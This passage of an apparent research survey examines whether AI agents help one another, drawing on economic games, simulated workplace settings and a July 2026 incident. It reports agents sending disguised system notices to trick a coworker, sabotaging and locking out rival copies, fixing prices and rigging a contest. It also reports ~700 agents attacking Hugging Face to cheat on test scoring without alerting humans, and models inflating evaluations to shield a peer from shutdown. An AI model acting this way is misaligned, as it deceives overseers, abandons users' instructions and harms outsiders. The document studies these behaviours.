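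*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) is the closest test of whether agents meet their own needs before helping. In a workplace-style setting, agents had a limited number of turns to complete their own tasks and could use some of them to do favours. The favour rate was 86 per cent with 15 turns, 43 per cent with 8 and 0 with 4. With 4 turns, the agents still completed 98 per cent of their own tasks, which looks like satisficing, with task completion as the threshold. But adding an instruction to the prompt to help where possible raised the favour rate with 4 turns to 87 per cent. The agents could therefore have helped with 4 turns, so the shortage of turns alone does not explain why they didn't.

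### Prompted roles and lasting dispositions

Assigning a role to a model changes its behaviour but does not make it the type of agent that the role describes. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asked a model to divide an endowment between itself and another player. On average, the model gave away 49.1 per cent in a generous role and 22.1 per cent in a selfish one. A self-interested agent would give nothing, and people in similar experiments give about 28 per cent.

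Small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour as much as giving it a role. When Masumori and Ikegami described their survival scenario as a game, GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials, down from five of six without that description. The sample is small, but the energy at stake was the same in both versions, and an agent with a fixed concern for others or for its own survival would have acted the same way in each. GPT-4o may have interpreted "game" as a cue about how to behave.

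Even stable cooperation can have several causes. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes cooperating out of concern for others from cooperating as a means to something else, such as earning a favour in return or supporting an agent with similar goals. It proposes changing one possible cause at a time. If an agent gives less when its partner will never learn of the gift, it was giving at least partly to influence the partner. If it treats two partners differently although both are equally useful to it, concern for others probably plays a part. If it treats them alike, the test is inconclusive, because the agent may care about both equally.

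Perrault and Wilder tried this approach on current frontier models in a simulated economy where agents earn credits by completing tasks. Each round costs an agent 10 credits, and the system shuts it down if its balance falls below 0. In one scenario, an agent with 9 credits chooses a package of tasks for itself and another agent that has 20. It must earn at least 1 credit to survive the round. A satisficing agent with that threshold would consider only packages that pay it at least 1 credit and choose the one that pays the other agent most. The setting could therefore directly test whether an agent applies such a minimum, although Perrault and Wilder designed it to study why agents cooperate.

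They found that different models cooperated for substantially different reasons. They also warn that current models do not have "very sticky behavioral dispositions" in this area, since reframing the task or suggesting a different role can change behaviour dramatically. The incentives are another weakness, because credits matter only if the model plays along with the scenario.

Training may have a more lasting effect than a prompt. In the sugar and spice simulation, Hsing and colleagues also gave the exploiter prompt to two populations of 100 agents, one fine-tuned on the Red-Black Game and one unmodified. The prompt told agents to put their own welfare first and treat trust as a liability. The fine-tuned agents completed 91.5 per cent of their trades and 85 per cent of them survived, compared with 21.6 and 13 per cent for the unmodified agents. The effect of the cooperative training carried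 over to a new game and persisted despite the prompt. Cooperation did not conflict with the agents' self-interest, though, because they needed to trade to stay alive.

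## Language models observed helping other agents at work

An agent at work has a task, some resources and perhaps a request for help from another agent. It must judge for itself how much the other agent's results matter, whereas in a game the prompt states what each outcome is worth. Researchers have tested this judgment in simulated workplaces and examined a real incident in July 2026, in which hundreds of agents helped each other attack another company's computers.

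### Seven work settings

Cassel and colleagues tested five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) alongside a second agent that was short of resources, struggling or badly treated. In the seven settings, a model

- shared a computing queue with a coworker
- shared software-testing capacity with a coworker
- shared a purchasing budget with a coworker
- managed a subagent, an agent working under its direction, that received insulting reviews
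- used a forum where another agent was failing at a difficult proof
- monitored a conversation in which one agent abused another
- designed an experiment that might be bad for the model it tested.

The standard prompts did not ask the model to look after the other agent. Cassel and colleagues were looking for welfare regard, which is consideration for another agent for its own sake. This could be concern for the other agent's experiences or for its preferences. They measured the two together because giving resources to a stuck agent could serve either.

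Averaged over all settings, Claude showed apparent regard 38 per cent of the time and the other models 27 to 32 per cent. This average combines nine measures that differ greatly in cost, from sending a kind message to giving up unfinished work. The models rank differently on each, as seven of the nine show (in per cent):

| Measure | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
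| Share of own jobs given up in the queue | 19 | 23 | 16 | 34 | 18 |
| Gives testing capacity | 36 | 95 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
| Gives purchasing money | 26 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Steps in against abuse | 68 | 24 | 62 | 97 | 56 |
| Comforts an insulted subagent | 69 | 16 | 45 | 1 | 34 |
| Comforts or praises a struggling peer | 15 | 5 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
| Offers to help a struggling peer | 3 | 3 | 29 | 0 | 12 |

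The other two measures come from the experiment-design setting. Claude voiced concern about the tested model's treatment in 45 per cent of cases. In 56 per cent it refused, removed the harmful part or added a protection, such as a way for the tested model to stop. Claude did these things most often, and Gemini almost never did them.

Kind words and practical help did not go together. Claude often comforted its subagent but rarely offered to help a peer, while Grok gave up the most jobs and comforted almost nobody. Grok's zeros on the forum are weak evidence of its concern for others, because it got stuck in a loop of posting idle status messages. Claude models also judged whether messages were comforting, and in some settings they were the only judges. This is a weakness because the study comes from Anthropic, Claude's developer. The figures for jobs, capacity and money come directly from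 system records.

### Giving up work for a coworker

In the computing queue, an altruistic agent that measured success by completed jobs would cancel one of its six long jobs, or 17 per cent of its work, to make room for its coworker's six short ones. Claude, Kimi and Gemini gave up close to this share on average, but they may have given up nothing in most runs and several jobs in others. Grok gave up about two jobs per run, more than its coworker should have needed.

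How much an agent gave up also depended on how the waiting agent behaved. When Grok was waiting, it asked for resources in only 23 per cent of runs, and its coworker gave up 10 per cent of its jobs on average. The other models asked in at least 86 per cent of runs, and their coworkers gave up 21 to 28 per cent. Like the Maasai herders, the models gave mostly on request. While waiting, Gemini attempted some form of cheating in 61 per cent of runs. It sent ten messages disguised as system notices telling the coworker to cancel its jobs, which the coworkers usually recognised as fakes.

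In the testing setting, the first agent had exactly enough capacity for its six batches of tests, and the second had none for its twelve smaller ones. The first agent could give up two of its batches so that the second could run all twelve. In the purchasing setting, the first agent could give up one of its six items so that the second could buy all eight on its list. The purchasing trade was better for the pair, because the second agent gained eight items for the one the first gave up, compared with six batches for each one given up in testing. An agent with a fixed self-weight that counted every batch and item equally would therefore help with purchasing whenever it helped with testing. But GPT helped in 95 per cent of testing sessions and 3 per cent of purchasing sessions, and Kimi showed almost the same pattern.

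The instructions probably explain part of the difference. In the purchasing setting, each agent was told to complete its assigned list and reminded that any money it gave away would be unavailable for its own items. The testing instructions set no such goal. When Cassel and colleagues gave Claude different roles in the testing setting, it nearly always shared capacity as a steward responsible for everyone's results, and almost never as an agent responsible for its own service.

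### Cost, distress and the recipient's name

Further experiments varied one condition at a time for Claude. In the monitoring setting, Cassel and colleagues told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in against the abuse:

| Conversations left unreviewed | 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude stepped in | 100% | 92% | 68% | 48% | 28% | 18% |

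These figures cover three of six conversations. In the other three, Claude stepped in at least 80 per cent of the time at every level of burden on other conversations. Because that burden did not fall on Claude's own work, the decline shows how Claude weighed competing duties, not how much it would sacrifice.

In one version of the forum setting, helping did put Claude's own work at risk. Another agent posted about its proof when Claude had about 12 minutes left, which it needed for its own task. Claude replied in 3 of 450 decisions when the post expressed at most moderate frustration, and in 292 of 300 when it expressed high or extreme distress. However, the moderate post ended with "Regrouping now", while in the next post up the scale, the agent wrote that it had been stuck for hours and doubted it could finish. A separate model had rated these two posts as equally distressed. Claude may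 therefore have responded to the other agent's need for help more than to its feelings.

In the purchasing setting, Cassel and colleagues changed the name that Claude saw without changing the agent behind it. Claude then gave money in the following share of sessions:

| Actual recipient | Labelled as Claude | Labelled as GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 59% | 15% |
| GPT | 51% | 26% |

A GPT agent labelled as Claude received money in 51 per cent of sessions, and a Claude agent labelled as GPT received it in 15 per cent. The recipient's actual model made no significant difference. An altruistic agent would ignore the name unless it indicated how well the recipient would use the money, and Claude rated the two models' abilities about equally. Across all settings, Gemini also favoured its own model family, whereas Grok treated other Grok agents worse than it treated other models.

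### Matching behaviour to a type

A self-interested agent would have kept everything in the three coworker settings, because the recipients had nothing to give back. The models in those settings behaved differently from newer models that defected when told to maximise their own points in a single game.

Claude behaved more like an agent that puts some weight on others' payoffs than like an altruistic agent, which counts every recipient's payoff equally, whatever its name. It behaved as if it put extra weight on agents labelled as Claude and a different weight on others in each role. Some of the giving did look altruistic, since 325 of the 403 agents that gave away testing capacity gave exactly the amount that cleared the recipient's backlog.

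The coworker settings cannot show whether a model is a satisficing agent, because the model never had a useful surplus. A model whose threshold was finishing all six batches of tests would give the coworker nothing, while one whose threshold was finishing four would give every time. To find a threshold, experimenters would have to vary how much the model already has. The forum test is evidence that Claude's threshold was not finishing its own task, because it nearly always answered a badly stuck peer even though that task needed the time.

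Even if a model's behaviour perfectly matched one type of agent, its motive would still be uncertain. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a model might dislike distressed text, follow human manners, extend its helpfulness from users to other agents, or assume that everyone shares a goal. A model might also share capacity because it believes its employer wants as much work done as possible. Managers that comforted a subagent also told it to ignore the insults in 91 per cent of cases, which could be kindness or a way to keep it working.

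The models' own explanations don't establish why they help, either. Claude usually cited efficiency when it gave to recipients labelled as Claude and its own task when it refused others, although the situations were otherwise identical. In a repeat of the purchasing test that included summaries of its reasoning, Claude mentioned the recipient's identity in half of the sessions and said in about a quarter that the identity had influenced its decision.

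### Agents with conflicting tasks

Agents with incompatible instructions can work against one another instead of helping. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to shut down one another's programs and lock one another out.

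Copies of Mythos 5, a newer model, reached a truce in 98 per cent of 120 runs, sometimes after one had locked out the others. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In many runs that ended in a truce, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

Even self-interested agents have reason to agree to a truce, because endless sabotage leaves every agent worse off. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest between the languages. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions, so those users did not get what they had asked for.

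Agents can also harm one another without hostility. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that shared a job queue kept sending requests to get their own work through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Sacrifices in the Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contains the clearest reports of agents giving something up to help one another. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, on a cybersecurity test. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They mainly hoped to learn how the test calculated their scores so that they could cheat.

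Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and they did not seem to rely on others to do their work. Some risked their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something. One tried a risky procedure for the group and never came back, and others then warned everyone not to repeat it. Another had a very large budget left but agreed to end its run early when others urged it to.

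Many of the agents that made these sacrifices seemed to think they had little to lose. Some volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves, and recruiters looked for agents that were close to the end of their budgets. One agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A self-interested agent that expects a payoff of 0 whatever it does has no reason to refuse, and a satisficing agent in the same position will help because its own payoff is the same for every option. The choices of agents with something left to lose are better evidence of motive. One such agent proposed a way to collect information for the group but withdrew its own attempt because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the small remaining benefit. An altruistic agent could have made the same choice.

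The agents also misjudged what they were giving up, because they thought a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI apparently used no such check. Agents that considered themselves disqualified could probably have passed with the answers they already had, so their sacrifices may have lowered the group's total score.

Most agents that joined the attack also hoped to gain something for themselves. Among 100 that joined at its peak, 97 wanted information about the scoring, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons. Many knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part. No agent alerted a human, and at most six considered it.

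These counts are rough. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the agents' reasons and could not check the results closely. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and its descriptions tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint.

### Concern, shared identity or habit

Some agents in the incident called their own help altruistic and expected nothing in return. If concern for others motivated the help, it should depend on what the recipient needs, regardless of who the recipient is. Claude's replies on the forum fit this explanation, but its gifts in the purchasing setting do not, because they depended on the recipient's name.

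An agent might instead regard other copies as part of itself, in which case its apparent altruism is self-interest. One Claude agent that shared testing capacity with another reasoned, "Since both parties are effectively me, I lean toward maximizing joint welfare". Cassel and colleagues raise the possibility that agents in the Hugging Face incident similarly identified with the whole swarm. However, being copies is neither necessary nor sufficient for agents to help one another, since two different models worked together in that incident and copies of the same model fought in Anthropic's experiment.

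A related explanation is that sacrifice is a commitment that benefits each agent on average. Suppose ten agents each have a 10 per cent chance of passing, but if one gives up its chance, the other nine each have a 50 per cent chance. An agent that did not yet know whether it would be sacrificed would have a 45 per cent chance under this arrangement, so it would favour it out of self-interest. If it were then chosen, it would have to act against its own interest to keep the commitment.

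Agents may help others out of a habit learned in training. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports OpenAI's view that training agents to work as subagents taught them to defer to other agents. An agent with this habit would probably make a sacrifice when another agent tells it to, while one that cares about the group would probably do so when it expects the group to benefit. Wijk and colleagues found both patterns. Some agents followed assignments or gave in to pressure, and one reasoned that it should "obey collective". Others volunteered or weighed the benefit to their peers. Both explanations could be true, because training could be what gives an agent concern for others or a shared identity.

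### Whose welfare counts

An altruistic agent maximises the welfare of the whole system, so its behaviour depends on who belongs to the system. In a pricing experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices through public listings.

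Suppose an item costs a seller 10, one buyer would pay up to 20 for it and another up to 15. At a price of 10, the buyers gain 10 and 5, and the sellers gain nothing. At an agreed price of 18, only the first buyer buys, gaining 2, and the sellers gain 8. The total gain for everyone falls from 15 to 10, but an agent that was altruistic only towards other sellers would prefer the higher price.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident similarly favored their peers over outsiders. An agent could raise its peers' scores by giving up its own chance to pass, but the attack gave the agents access to Hugging Face's private databases and code. The attack also worked against OpenAI, which owned all the agents and wanted to measure their abilities, because scores obtained by cheating don't measure those abilities. The agents did not ignore outsiders completely. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of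 some private data because it judged that this would be manipulative.

A model that treats its peers unequally can also harm people outside the group. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lending service whose agent offers less credit to GPT agents than to Claude agents, which is unfair to the customers the GPT agents represent. They also cite a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which all eight models tested went against their operators' intentions to protect another model from shutdown, for instance by inflating its evaluations.

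Making agents less responsive to their peers would create different problems. Anderson warns that agents trained to resist exploitation may hold their goals so firmly that they escalate conflicts or resist correction, while agents trained to cooperate may collude. A single agent's behaviour also does not reliably predict what a group will do. Anderson describes a case in which hackers split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, so each agent could follow its instructions without recognising the harm to people outside the group.
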